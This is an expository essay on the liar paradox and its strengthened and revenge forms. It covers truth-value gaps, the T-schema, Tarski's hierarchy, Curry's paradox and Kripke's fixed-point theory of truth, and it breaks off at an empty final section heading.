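# The strengthened liar and revenge problems for theories of truth

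## Truth, the simple liar and truth-value gaps

The liar paradox derives a contradiction from a sentence such as "This sentence is false" and a few ordinary principles about truth and logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* attributes its oldest form to Eubulides of Miletus, who in the fourth century BCE asked whether a man who says that he is lying says something true or something false. Medieval logicians studied the paradox at length, and in the twentieth century mathematical logicians used formal languages to state exactly which principles the argument needs. A consistent theory of truth has to give up or restrict at least one of these principles.

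The simple liar is the sentence "This sentence is false". A natural first reply is that it is neither true nor false. The strengthened liar, "This sentence is not true", defeats the simple form of that reply. More careful theories escape the strengthened liar too, but many of them then face a revenge problem, which is a new paradox built from a notion that the theory uses, or seems to need, to classify the liar. The principles behind these paradoxes are already present in the simple liar.

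### The T-schema and what truth is for

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The logician Alfred Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, turned this platitude into a test. A definition of truth for a language is adequate, he proposed, only if it implies an equivalence of this form for every sentence of the language. The general pattern is the T-schema:

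"A" is true if and only if A.

The quotation marks on the left form a name for the sentence, while on the right the speaker uses the sentence itself. Logicians abbreviate "'A' is true" to something like Tr⟨A⟩.

It helps to treat the two halves of the T-schema as separate inferences, called capture (from A to Tr⟨A⟩) and release (from Tr⟨A⟩ to A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) points out that few notions obey both. Knowledge obeys release but not capture, because whatever is known is true but not every truth is known. Possibility obeys only capture. The division also matters because in some non-classical logics both inferences are valid although the "if and only if" sentence is not a theorem. The strongest version of the idea is transparent truth, on which A and Tr⟨A⟩ can replace each other anywhere outside quotation marks.

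The word "true" is useful for generalizing, even if "'Snow is white' is true" comes to the same thing as "Snow is white". Someone who trusts a witness but missed her testimony can say "Everything she said is true". Without the word "true", he would need a separate clause for every sentence she might have uttered, such as "if she said that the gate was open, then the gate was open". The word also lets a person endorse all the consequences of a theory, of which there are infinitely many. These uses depend on capture and release. For example, when someone who trusts the witness learns that she said "The gate was open", release lets him conclude that the gate was open. Deflationists hold that there is little more to truth than this, and many of them would rather revise logic than restrict capture and release.

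### How a sentence can speak of itself

The easiest way to make a sentence refer to itself is to give it a name that occurs in it. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Saul Kripke (1975) used "Jack" as a name for the sentence "Jack is short", which makes the sentence about itself. This is not circular, because the string of letters exists before anyone interprets it and can be given any name.

Self-reference can also be accidental. In Charles Parsons's example, from Parsons (1974), *The Liar Paradox*, a person writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realizing that he is in room 101. In another room, the same words would not be paradoxical. In Kripke's example, Jones says "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false", and Nixon says "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true". Suppose that Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split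 between true and false, and that Jones has said nothing else about it (or nothing else that is untrue). Each remark is then true if and only if it is false. Kripke concluded that we cannot identify paradoxical sentences by their grammar or meaning alone, because the facts that make a sentence paradoxical may lie outside it. Even experts can miss paradoxical sentences. Bertrand Russell is said to have asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and to have regarded Moore's "no" as the only falsehood Moore ever uttered. Kripke noted that if everything else Moore said was true, that "no" was a liar sentence.

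A ban on naming sentences, or on careless blackboards, would not help, because arithmetic supplies self-reference by itself. Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a number to every expression of a formal language, so that statements about numbers can double as statements about sentences. The result known as diagonalization then holds for any theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic: for every condition φ(x) that the language can express, there is a sentence B for which the theory proves

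B if and only if φ⟨B⟩,

where ⟨B⟩ is now the numeral for B's own code number. Informally, B says of itself that it satisfies φ. Put "is false" for φ and the simple liar appears. Kripke's verdict was that self-referential sentences are as legitimate as arithmetic.

### The contradiction, step by step

Let *l* name the sentence "*l* is false", and call a sentence false when its negation is true.

1. *l* is true or *l* is false. This is an instance of bivalence, the principle that every sentence is either true or false (and, in its full form, not both).
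2. Suppose that *l* is true. By release, *l* is false. So on this supposition *l* is both.
3. Suppose instead that *l* is false. That is exactly what *l* says, so by capture *l* is true. Again *l* is both.
4. Either way, then, *l* is both true and false.
5. Since *l* is false, its negation is true. Release, applied to *l* and to its negation, gives "*l* is false" and "*l* is not false".

Line 4 depends on reasoning by cases, which says that if C follows from A, and C also follows from B, then C follows from "A or B". In classical logic, the contradiction in line 5 implies every sentence, by the principle of explosion. To prove 1 + 1 = 3, for example, we can infer L from "L and not L", and then infer "L or 1 + 1 = 3", since a disjunction follows from either of its parts. We can also infer "not L" from "L and not L", which rules out the first part of the disjunction and leaves 1 + 1 = 3. The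 same proof works for any other sentence, so a theory that contains both the liar argument and classical logic is trivial, meaning that every sentence is a theorem.

The argument uses bivalence only at line 1, so the first reply is to deny bivalence and say that *l* has a gap, meaning that it is neither true nor false. This reply would be weak if its only merit were to block the paradox, but gaps have some independent appeal. Kripke borrowed the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that a sentence is an attempt to make a statement, and that the attempt can fail. Strawson had discussed "The present king of France is bald". These words are meaningful, since there are circumstances in which they would have made a statement, but in the actual circumstances they make none.

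Denying line 1 is not quite enough, because lines 2 and 3 each end in a contradiction without using bivalence. Classical logic also contains reductio, the rule that if supposing A leads to a contradiction, one may conclude "not A". Applied to these lines, it yields "*l* is not true" and "*l* is not false", which together are the gap theorist's own view. But "*l* is not false" is the negation of *l*. By capture that negation is true, which means that *l* is false after all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an informal version of this argument and concludes that the gap reply fails. That is too quick, since a defender can reply in two ways. She can restrict capture, and so assert that *l* is not false without conceding that her assertion is true. Or she can hold that "*l* is false", which is just *l*, has a gap, that its negation has one too, and that reductio is not valid for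 sentences like these. The strong Kleene tables below make the second option precise.

### Bivalence and excluded middle

The law of excluded middle is the claim that every sentence of the form "A or not A" holds. It is a law of logic and does not contain the word "true", whereas bivalence is a claim about truth and falsity. Tarski insisted on this distinction, which matters here because a theorist may accept one principle and reject the other. For instance, Bas van Fraassen's valuation scheme makes "A or not A" true even when A is neither true nor false.

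Given capture and release, excluded middle and bivalence are equivalent. Suppose "A or not A". If A, then Tr⟨A⟩ by capture; if not A, then Tr⟨not A⟩ by capture, so A is false. Reasoning by cases gives "A is true or A is false". Release gives the converse, from bivalence to excluded middle. So a theory that keeps capture, release and reasoning by cases but denies bivalence must stop accepting some instances of excluded middle. Logicians call such a theory paracomplete.

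### The strong Kleene tables

The mathematician Stephen Kleene designed his strong three-valued tables for computations that may never return an answer. Write 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for the middle value. Negation exchanges 1 and 0 and leaves ½ where it is:

| A | not A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 |

A conjunction takes the lower of the two values, and a disjunction takes the higher:

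| A and B | B = 1 | B = ½ | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A = 1** | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| **A = ½** | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| **A = 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| A or B | B = 1 | B = ½ | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A = 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **A = ½** | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **A = 0** | 1 | ½ | 0 |

On this approach, a compound gets a classical value as soon as its settled parts determine one. For example, "Snow is white or *l*" has value 1 and "Snow is black and *l*" has value 0, whatever the status of *l*.

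The tables leave the meaning of ½ open. On one reading, a sentence with value ½ is neither true nor false, and a valid argument never leads from premises with value 1 to a conclusion with a lower value. The resulting logic is K3. Excluded middle fails in it, since "A or not A" has value ½ when A does. K3 has no logical truths, because if every simple sentence has value ½, so does every compound of them. Explosion is trivially valid in K3 because "A and not A" never has value 1. Reductio fails, because a contradiction follows from "A and not A", yet "not (A and not A)" can have value ½.

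The other reading treats ½ as a glut, the status of a sentence that is both true and false. Sentences with value ½ can then be asserted, and an argument is valid if it never leads from premises with value 1 or ½ to a conclusion with value 0. This logic is LP, the Logic of Paradox, which the philosopher Graham Priest proposed. Excluded middle holds in LP because "A or not A" never has a value below ½. Explosion fails when A has value ½ and B has value 0. The last step of the proof above, from "L or 1 + 1 = 3" and "not L" to 1 + 1 = 3, is therefore invalid, since both premises can have value ½ while the conclusion has value 0. LP is paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction does not imply everything, so one can accept the liar argument through line 5 and stop there.

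### Tarski's theorem and the hierarchy of languages

Tarski held that two assumptions produce the liar paradox. The first is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. The second is that the language is "semantically closed", meaning that it has names for its own sentences and a truth predicate that applies to them and obeys the T-schema. He thought it unnecessary even to discuss the consequences of changing logic, so he gave up semantically closed languages.

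Tarski's undefinability theorem states that if a classical language has enough arithmetic to describe its own syntax, no predicate of that language applies to exactly its true sentences. If Tr were such a predicate, diagonalization would give a sentence B equivalent to "not Tr⟨B⟩". B would then be true if and only if Tr did not apply to it, and so if and only if B was not true.

Tarski showed how to define truth for one language in another. The object language L₀ contains no truth predicate for itself. The metalanguage L₁ contains everything in L₀, names for L₀'s sentences, a predicate "true in L₀", and some further logical resources that L₀ lacks. Defining truth for L₁ requires a language L₂, and so on. The liar paradox does not arise at any level. For example, the sentence of L₁ that says of itself that it is false in L₀ is not a sentence of L₀, so it is not false in L₀. It is therefore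 false in L₁, which is not a contradiction because falsity in L₁ and falsity in L₀ are different properties.

Tarski's hierarchy is hard to fault as an account of mathematical languages, and he claimed little more for it. He thought the question of whether everyday language is consistent had no exact meaning, because nobody has specified exactly which strings of words are its sentences. Kripke argued that the hierarchy could not describe the ordinary word "true". English has only one such word. A defender may answer that speakers attach a silent subscript to it, fixed by context, but a speaker who says "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false" generally has no idea what level Nixon's utterances belong to. Nixon may have called someone a liar, or said that somebody told the truth in calling someone else a liar. If the speaker picks too low a subscript, she fails to say what she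 meant.

A worse case for the hierarchy arises if John Dean, Nixon's former White House counsel, says "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false", while Nixon says "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false". Each man means to include the other's remark, but in the hierarchy at most one of them can, because a sentence can attribute truth or falsity only to sentences at lower levels. Yet people can often work out who is right. If Dean has made even one other true statement about Watergate, Nixon's remark is false. Dean's remark is then true if everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, and false otherwise. The example doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that a theory of the word people actually use should let the facts determine each sentence's level. Kripke's alternative was a single truth predicate that is only partially defined.

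### The Curry sentence

Every theory that keeps one unrestricted truth predicate and changes the logic must also deal with Curry's paradox, which involves neither falsity nor negation. Haskell Curry published an earlier version of the paradox in 1942. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), Peter Geach and Martin Löb first gave it in terms of truth alone, in 1955. Let *c* name the sentence "If *c* is true, then 1 = 0".

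1. Suppose that *c* is true. By release, if *c* is true then 1 = 0; so, by modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B), 1 = 0.
2. The supposition that *c* is true has led to 1 = 0. So if *c* is true, then 1 = 0.
3. Line 2 is *c* itself, so by capture *c* is true, and modus ponens gives 1 = 0.

The argument uses capture, release, modus ponens and a principle called contraction. It does not use bivalence, excluded middle or explosion, so rejecting all three does not block it. In conditional form, contraction is the move from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". The argument relies on it because line 1 uses the supposition twice, once to obtain the conditional and once to apply it, and line 2 discharges the supposition as though it had been used only once.

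K3 and LP can handle the Curry sentence only because their conditionals are so weak. If "if A then B" abbreviates "not A or B", then *c* can take the value ½ in either logic. In K3 the step to line 2 fails, and not even "if A then A" is a logical truth. The T-schema fails too, because its instances for sentences like *l* have value ½. In LP modus ponens fails. Neither logic, then, has a conditional that satisfies both modus ponens and "if A then A". A theorist who adds one and keeps capture and release has to make sure that contraction fails for it. Otherwise the Curry sentence again yields a proof of 1 = 0 and of every other sentence.

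## "This sentence is not true": the strengthened liar

The gap reply has some hope against the simple liar because "false" is a narrow word. A sentence with a third status is not false, so calling the simple liar a gap does not immediately make it right about itself. "Not true" is wider, since it covers every status except truth. Let λ (lambda) name the sentence

λ is not true.

In symbols, λ is the sentence not Tr⟨λ⟩, and diagonalization supplies an equivalent sentence in any language with a truth predicate and some arithmetic. This is the strengthened liar. Three different arguments lead from λ to a contradiction, and a theory can block one of them and still fall to another. Between them they use nine premises:

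1. Self-reference: λ is the sentence "λ is not true", so whoever asserts one asserts the other.
2. Release, from "A is true" to A.
3. Capture, from A to "A is true".
4. Excluded middle: λ is true or λ is not true.
5. Reasoning by cases.
6. Reductio.
7. The gap step: if λ is neither true nor false, then λ is not true.
8. Explosion.
9. Structural rules: a reasoner may use a supposition more than once, and may chain valid arguments together.

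The standard argument goes by cases.

1. λ is true or λ is not true, by excluded middle.
2. Suppose that λ is true. Release gives λ, which is the sentence "λ is not true". So on this supposition λ is both true and not true.
3. Suppose that λ is not true. That is λ itself, so by capture λ is true. Again λ is both.
4. Reasoning by cases, λ is both true and not true. By explosion, every sentence follows.

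Giving up excluded middle does not stop the paradox, because reductio can do the same work.

1. Suppose that λ is true. By release, λ is not true, which contradicts the supposition.
2. By reductio, λ is not true.
3. Line 2 is λ, so by capture λ is true. This contradicts line 2.

Nik Weaver uses this form of the argument in *Constructive Truth and Circularity* (2010) to show that intuitionistic logic, which drops excluded middle but keeps reductio, does not by itself block the paradox.

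The remaining argument starts from the gap theorist's own diagnosis.

1. λ is neither true nor false.
2. By the gap step, λ is not true.
3. Line 2 is λ, so by capture λ is true. This contradicts line 2.

This derivation does not use release, excluded middle, reasoning by cases or reductio, so a theorist who rejects all four still cannot assert line 1 if she accepts capture. The derivation also works if line 1 assigns any other status that rules out truth.

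### The name

Bas van Fraassen introduced the name "strengthened liar" in *Presupposition, Implication, and Self-Reference* (1968), reprinted in Bartlett's *Reflexivity* (1992). He wanted a paradox for "enlightened philosophers who are not taken in by bivalence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Liar Paradox* credits him, slightly loosely, with naming the "not true" sentence. His sentence was "What I say is either false or neither true nor false", which is equivalent to λ if every sentence is exactly one of true, false or neither.

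Brian Skyrms's *Return of the Liar* (1970), on three-valued logic and the concept of truth, followed two years later. The terminology has varied. Gaifman (1992) reports that some writers say "the metaliar", and he shortens the name to "the strong liar". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now more often use "strengthened liar" for a revenge-like paradox in the style of Charles Parsons.

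### What it costs to deny each premise

Tarski denied self-reference in the sense that no language in his hierarchy contains its own truth predicate. One drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that even "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" needs two different truth predicates. Banning self-reference alone might not prevent paradox. Stephen Yablo described an infinite sequence of sentences, each of which says that all the later ones are not true. Suppose that sentence *m* is true. Then sentence *m* + 1 and all the sentences after it are not true. But sentence *m* + 1 says only that the sentences after it are not true, so it is true, which is a contradiction. Hence no sentence in the sequence is true. But then every sentence after the first is untrue, which makes the first one true. No sentence in the sequence refers to itself, though philosophers still dispute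 whether the sequence is circular in some less obvious way.

A theorist who keeps classical logic has to restrict release or capture. Suppose she keeps capture and drops release. If λ were not true, it would be true, so λ is true. But "λ is true" contradicts λ, so her theory asserts both "λ is true" and "not λ". Suppose instead that she keeps release and drops capture, as a classical version of Kripke's theory does. The reductio argument then gives "λ is not true", which is λ itself, so her theory asserts λ and also denies that λ is true. Either result is consistent, but it damages the ordinary use of "true" to endorse what someone said. In the first theory, a speaker can call a remark true without being committed to it, and in the second, a speaker can accept a remark while denying that it is true.

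Weaver has an independent reason to doubt release. In constructive mathematics, "A is true" means that A has a proof. Capture is then harmless, since anyone who has a proof of A can exhibit it. Release requires a method for turning any proof that A has a proof into a proof of A, and such a method works only if every accepted proof is sound, including proofs that themselves use release. He regards this as circular. Without release, one can prove "not λ" but cannot prove that any contradiction is true.

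Paul Horwich proposed that a classical theorist give up only the troublesome instances of the T-schema. Vann McGee showed in 1992 that this does not single out a theory, because there are uncountably many maximal consistent sets of instances, and no mechanical procedure can list the members of any of them. The theorist therefore needs another test for which instances to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several, such as Volker Halbach's rule that "true" must not occur under an odd number of negations.

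Another option is to allow capture and release only for sentences that the theory has proved outright. This blocks the first two derivations, because there "λ is true" is only a supposition. Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard developed a classical theory of this kind. McGee showed that the theory proves of each number that it satisfies a certain condition, but also proves that not every number does. He used a sentence that says, in effect, that not every result of putting "it is true that" in front of that same sentence, any number of times, is true. The theory is consistent, but its truth predicate cannot be interpreted over the ordinary numbers alone.

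Paracomplete theorists such as Kripke and Hartry Field do not accept excluded middle for λ. The second derivation shows that they must give up reductio too. They can derive an absurdity from "λ is true", but they may not conclude that λ is not true. The third derivation shows that they cannot assert that λ is a gap either. They therefore need a way to reject a sentence without asserting its negation.

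Van Fraassen kept excluded middle and gave up reasoning by cases for arguments that use capture or release. For him, "λ is true or λ is not true" is a logical truth, but neither half has a truth value. He called it the basic lesson of the liar that even assertions of truth and falsity do not always obey bivalence. But because "λ is not true" also lacks a truth value, the original gap reply can no longer be given as a true statement about λ. Saying that "λ is true" has a gap requires a further language. He conceded that no such language would let him say everything relevant without some presupposition that could fail.

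Priest denies explosion and accepts that λ is both true and not true. He must then give up the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, which is invalid in the logic LP.

A smaller group of logicians blames the structural rules. Line 2 of the argument by cases uses the supposition "λ is true" twice, first to derive "λ is not true" and then as the other half of the contradiction. Noncontractive logics do not allow one supposition to be used twice. Ellie Ripley and others instead restrict chaining, which joins a proof of a premise to an argument from that premise. Their theory keeps every classically valid argument and has "λ is true and λ is not true" as a theorem. Every sentence follows from that theorem, but because chaining can fail, not every sentence is a theorem. The restriction is a serious drawback, since mathematicians rely on chaining whenever they use an earlier result.

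The gap step is the hardest premise to deny, because "neither true nor false" seems to imply "not true". There are still two proposed ways to avoid its consequences.

### Calling λ meaningless

A common first reaction is that λ is meaningless rather than neither true nor false. Weaver replies that a meaningless sentence is not true. The third derivation therefore still works with "meaningless" in its first line.

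A defender can reply that a meaningless sentence expresses nothing, so capture does not apply to it. But she then cannot say that λ is not true, though this follows from her view, because "λ is not true" is the sentence she has just called meaningless. She also needs to explain why λ is meaningless. "This sentence is not in Italian" has much the same structure, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and it is meaningful. Yannis Stephanou makes a related point in *Aspects of Paradox*. "λ is true" attributes a property to a definite string of words, so it is hard to see how it could fail to express anything, and λ is just its negation.

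The paradox also survives in a new form. If the language includes the word "meaningless", it contains the sentence "This sentence is either false or meaningless". Suppose that every declarative sentence is true, false or meaningless. If the new sentence is true, it is false or meaningless, and so not true. If it is not true, it is false or meaningless, which makes it true. Van Fraassen foresaw that anyone who adds a fourth status beyond true, false and neither would meet a "Strengthened Strengthened Liar", and so on without end. Someone who holds that only propositions, not sentences, can be true also meets a version of the paradox, "This sentence does not express a true proposition".

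### Two kinds of "not"

A gap theorist can instead claim that "not" is ambiguous. When she says "λ is not true", she asserts λ only if her "not" means the same as the "not" in λ. Strong Kleene negation makes "not A" gappy when A is gappy, while exclusion negation makes "not A" true whenever A has any status other than true.

| A | gap-preserving "not A" | exclusion "not A" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
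| ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Stephanou notes that standard semantics gives two rules for negation. The first makes "not A" true if and only if A is false, and the second makes it true if and only if A is not true. The rules differ only when A is neither true nor false, so anyone who says that the simple liar is neither has to abandon one of them. Van Fraassen kept the first and described it as one possible convention.

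Suppose the "not" in λ preserves gaps. If λ has value ½, "λ is true" and "λ is not true" can both have value ½ as well. The theorist's remark that λ is not true uses exclusion negation, so it can have value 1 without contradiction.

This works for λ, but the language in which she makes the remark contains exclusion negation, so it can express a new paradoxical sentence. Let μ (mu) be the sentence "μ is not true", where "not" is exclusion negation, and assume that μ and "μ is true" always have the same value. If that value is 1, then μ, as the exclusion negation of "μ is true", has value 0. If it is 0 or ½, then μ has value 1. So μ cannot consistently have any of the three values. Kripke's construction gives A and "A is true" the same value, so it cannot include exclusion negation. The theorist can say that her language does not contain it either, but then she cannot express her true remark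 about λ.

### When the two liars differ

Some theories make no distinction between the simple and the strengthened liar. Suppose that truth is transparent and that a sentence is false when its negation is true. Then the following are all equivalent:

- A is false.
- "Not A" is true.
- Not A.
- "A" is not true.

The step to the third line removes "is true" from the negation, and the step to the fourth applies it to A itself, inside the "not". "This sentence is false" and "This sentence is not true" are therefore equivalent in content, so neither can be harder to handle than the other. Stephanou reaches a similar result from a schema for falsity: "A" is false if and only if not A. For the simple liar *l*, the schema gives "*l* is false if and only if *l* is not false", which is paradoxical without any appeal to bivalence.

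"This sentence is not true" differs from "This sentence is false" only if "not true" covers more than "false". In the language that van Fraassen built for ordinary truth-value gaps, "The King of France is bald" has no truth value. The claim that it is true is false, so one can truly say that it is not true, even though its negation is not true either. A sentence and the claim that it is true can therefore differ in status, so truth in this language is not transparent. The strengthened liar is thus an additional problem mainly for people who want to assert that there are gaps.

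A believer in transparent truth has a different problem, because the claim that λ is neither true nor false is then equivalent to the claim that it is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the derivation. To say that λ is neither true nor false is to say that λ is not true and that "not λ" is not true. The first part is λ itself, which is equivalent to "λ is true". The second part is equivalent to "not not λ", and so to λ. Since λ is the sentence "λ is not true", it is also equivalent to "not λ", and so to "'not λ' is true", which means that λ is false. The derivation holds in K3 and in LP. A paracomplete theorist who accepts transparency should therefore reject both claims, while a paraconsistent theorist can accept both.

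### Why Russell's paradox has no strengthened version

Russell's paradox closely resembles the liar. Naive set theory holds that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that satisfy it. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Then R is a member of itself if and only if it is not. In *Minimalism, Deflationism, and Paradoxes* (2009), Michael Glanzberg derives both paradoxes from a single schema, on which things satisfy a formula if and only if the formula holds of them. Russell's paradox arises for formulas with one free variable, and the liar arises for formulas with none. Yet set theorists have a standard solution to Russell's paradox, and Glanzberg asks why nobody has found a strengthened version that defeats it.

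Glanzberg's example on the side of truth is a theory P that replaces the T-schema with rules of proof. P proves A if and only if it proves "A is true", and it proves "not A" if and only if it proves "A is not true". P is consistent, and it proves neither "λ is true" nor "λ is not true". But someone who reflects on P from outside may reason that P captures truth, that λ does not come out true in P, and hence that λ is not true, which is λ itself. P cannot carry out this reasoning, but Glanzberg thinks it compelling enough to need an answer.

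The reasoning needs more than P's failure to prove "λ is true". Any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms can be listed mechanically leaves some arithmetical sentences undecided, and nobody infers that all of those are untrue. The reasoning is compelling against someone who takes P's failure to decide λ to mean that λ is neither true nor false.

For sets, Glanzberg uses Bernays–Gödel set theory, which distinguishes sets from proper classes, collections that cannot be members of anything. R is a proper class. Asking whether R satisfies the condition "is a set that is not a member of itself" does not restart the paradox. R fails the condition because it is not a set, and this would lead to a contradiction only if the condition were about failing to fall under a class rather than about membership among sets.

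Glanzberg attributes the difference to what he calls divisiveness. A divisive theory marks off its subject matter from everything else. The axioms of set theory, together with the picture of sets as built in stages from the empty set, partly describe which sets there are and give a reason to exclude R. Minimalists hold that truth has no underlying nature and that the T-schema, or a substitute such as P's rules, is all there is to say about it. They have no account of which sentences are capable of truth, and so no comparable reason to exclude λ. Glanzberg concludes that minimalism is untenable.

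Glanzberg allows that set theory has a difficulty of its own, since it is not obvious why the boundary between sets and classes falls where it does, but he denies that this is a paradox. Even a reason to exclude λ would not be enough, because a sentence that cannot be true is still not true. Set theorists avoid the analogous step because they have two notions, membership in a set and falling under a class, and R's failure to fall under the class does not make it a member of anything. To copy their solution, a theory of truth would need a second notion of truth to say that λ is not true in the first sense. Tarski's hierarchy has such a notion at every level, but a theory with one truth predicate for its whole language does not.

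## Kripke's fixed-point theory and what it cannot say

Kripke wanted a single word "true" that applies to sentences containing that very word, as the English word does. He achieved this by leaving undecided whether the word applies to some sentences. He imagines explaining "true" to someone who does not yet understand it. We tell them that they may assert that a sentence is true exactly when they may assert the sentence itself, and may deny that it is true exactly when they may deny the sentence itself.

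At first the learner can apply the rule only to sentences that do not contain "true". He is willing to assert "Snow is white", so he now asserts "'Snow is white' is true". Suppose he also knows that the *New York Daily News* of October 7, 1971 printed the sentence "Snow is white". He can then conclude that some sentence in that day's paper is true, and by the rule he can call this conclusion true as well. Step by step he applies "true" to more sentences that contain it. Kripke turned this process into a mathematical construction.

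### The construction

Kripke starts with a classical language that can describe its own sentences but has no truth predicate, and adds the predicate "true". Instead of the single set that interprets a classical predicate, he gives "true" two disjoint sets, an extension containing the things of which it is true and an anti-extension containing the things of which it is false. A sentence A may be in neither set, in which case "A is true" has the value ½ in the strong Kleene tables. Kripke insisted that ½ marks the lack of a truth value and is not an extra truth value.

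At stage 0 the extension and anti-extension of the truth predicate are both empty. We evaluate every sentence of the enlarged language using these sets. The sentences with value 1 form the extension at stage 1, and those with value 0 go into the anti-extension, along with everything that is not a sentence. We then repeat the process with the new sets. Beall (2007), in *Prolegomenon to future revenge*, compares this to writing two very big books, The Truth and The False, one chapter at a time, with chapter zero of each left blank.

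A six-sentence language is enough to illustrate the construction. The table gives each sentence's value at each stage, and the bottom row lists the sentences in the extension at that stage.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s: Snow is white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a: s is true | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d: s is true or λ is true | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b: a is true | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
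| k: k is true | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| λ: λ is not true | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Extension of "true" | empty | s | s, a, d | s, a, b, d |

The sentence s does not contain "true", so it has value 1 from the start and enters the extension at stage 1. This gives a and d the value 1, so they enter at stage 2. Now b has value 1, and it enters at stage 3. Evaluating all six sentences at stage 3 yields the same extension again, so nothing changes after that. (If the language also contained "Snow is black", that sentence would enter the anti-extension at stage 1.)

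The sentence d enters the extension even though one of its two disjuncts is about λ, because in the strong Kleene tables one true disjunct makes a disjunction true. The truth-teller, k, never enters, since it could have value 1 only if it were already in the extension. λ never enters either. To have value 1 at some stage, it would have to be in the anti-extension at that stage, and so have had value 0 one stage earlier. That would require it to be in the extension at the earlier stage, and so on back to stage 0, where both sets are empty.

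### Why the process stops

In the small language the process stops because there are only six sentences, but the general proof depends on monotonicity. One interpretation of "true" extends another if each of its two sets includes the other's corresponding set. Monotonicity means that extending the interpretation may give a value to a sentence that had none, but never changes a 1 or a 0. The strong Kleene tables guarantee this. A disjunction has value 1 exactly when at least one of its parts does, and value 0 exactly when both parts do, so it keeps its value as long as the parts keep theirs. The same holds for conjunction and negation, and for "all" and "some", which work like long conjunctions and disjunctions.

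It follows that each stage extends the one before. Stage 1 extends stage 0 because the sets at stage 0 are empty. If stage *n* + 1 extends stage *n*, every sentence with value 1 or 0 at stage *n* keeps that value at stage *n* + 1, so stage *n* + 2 extends stage *n* + 1.

Finite stages are not enough for a realistic language, which has infinitely many sentences. Consider the sentence "Every sentence in this series is true", where the series begins with s, "s is true" and "'s is true' is true". The members of the series enter the extension of "true" one at a time, so no finite stage contains them all. Kripke therefore added a stage ω after all the finite ones, which collects everything that entered earlier. At stage ω the sentence about the series has value 1. The process continues with stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, with another collecting stage after each infinite run of stages.

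The process cannot add new sentences forever, because the sentences form a set and the sequence of stages is longer than any set. It therefore reaches a stage where nothing new enters. This stage is a fixed point, where A and "A is true" always have the same value. Kripke reported that, for the language of arithmetic, the process reaches this point at the first nonrecursive ordinal, roughly the first position in the sequence too far along for any computer program to describe.

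This fixed point is also the least one, meaning that every other fixed point extends it. Let F be any fixed point. F extends stage 0, since the sets there are empty. If F extends some stage, then F also extends the next one, by monotonicity and the fact that re-evaluating F gives F back. The collecting stages add nothing not already in F, so F extends every stage, including this fixed point.

Tarski's theorem makes the gap indispensable, but the strong Kleene tables can be replaced. The fixed-point proof uses only their monotonicity, so other monotone schemes also have fixed points. Robert Martin and Peter Woodruff independently proved a version for the weak Kleene scheme, in which a compound has a gap whenever any part of it does. Under that scheme d would never receive a truth value, because λ never does.

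### Grounded and paradoxical sentences

Kripke called a sentence grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point. Its level is the stage at which it first gets that value, so s has level 0, a and d have level 1, and b has level 2. Nobody has to choose these levels in advance. Suppose Dean has made one other true remark about Watergate, of level 3. Nixon's "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false" then gets the value 0 at stage 4. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is false, Dean's matching remark about Nixon gets the value 1 at stage 5 or later. Tarski's fixed levels could not accommodate this exchange. In a fixed point, Kripke can also define Tarski's "true₁" as "true and not containing the word 'true'", and define every other predicate of the finite Tarski hierarchy similarly.

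Both k and λ are ungrounded, but they differ in other fixed points. If we put k into the extension at stage 0, it has the value 1 from the start and keeps it, so the construction reaches a fixed point in which k is true. Putting k into the anti-extension instead leads to a fixed point in which k is false. The learner's rule permits either choice and gives no reason to prefer one.

Unlike k, λ has the value ½ in every fixed point. It must have the same value as "λ is true", and it is also the negation of "λ is true", so its value *v* must satisfy *v* = 1 − *v*. Kripke defined a sentence as paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point, so λ is paradoxical, while k is ungrounded but not paradoxical.

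Some ungrounded sentences are less arbitrary than k. "Either this sentence or its negation is true" is true in some fixed points and false in none, since if it were false its negation would be true, which would make the sentence true. "k or not k" is also true in some fixed points and false in none, but it has a truth value only in fixed points that give k one, and the choice of k's value is arbitrary. Kripke called a fixed point intrinsic if none of the truth values it assigns conflicts with those in any other fixed point. There is a largest intrinsic fixed point, which gives truth values to as many sentences as possible without arbitrary choices. Kripke did not say which fixed point best represents English, and he was not sure that the question had a definite answer.

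That agnosticism causes a difficulty for the definition of "paradoxical", which refers to all fixed points. In his master's thesis, *Expressive Limitations and the Liar's Revenge*, Lui (2019) follows Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap in arguing that some fixed points misrepresent the ordinary concept of truth. If so, it is unclear why those fixed points should help to decide which sentences are paradoxical. The worry does not affect λ, which has no value in any fixed point, but it could affect a sentence that gets a value only in fixed points that misrepresent the concept.

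### The status of λ

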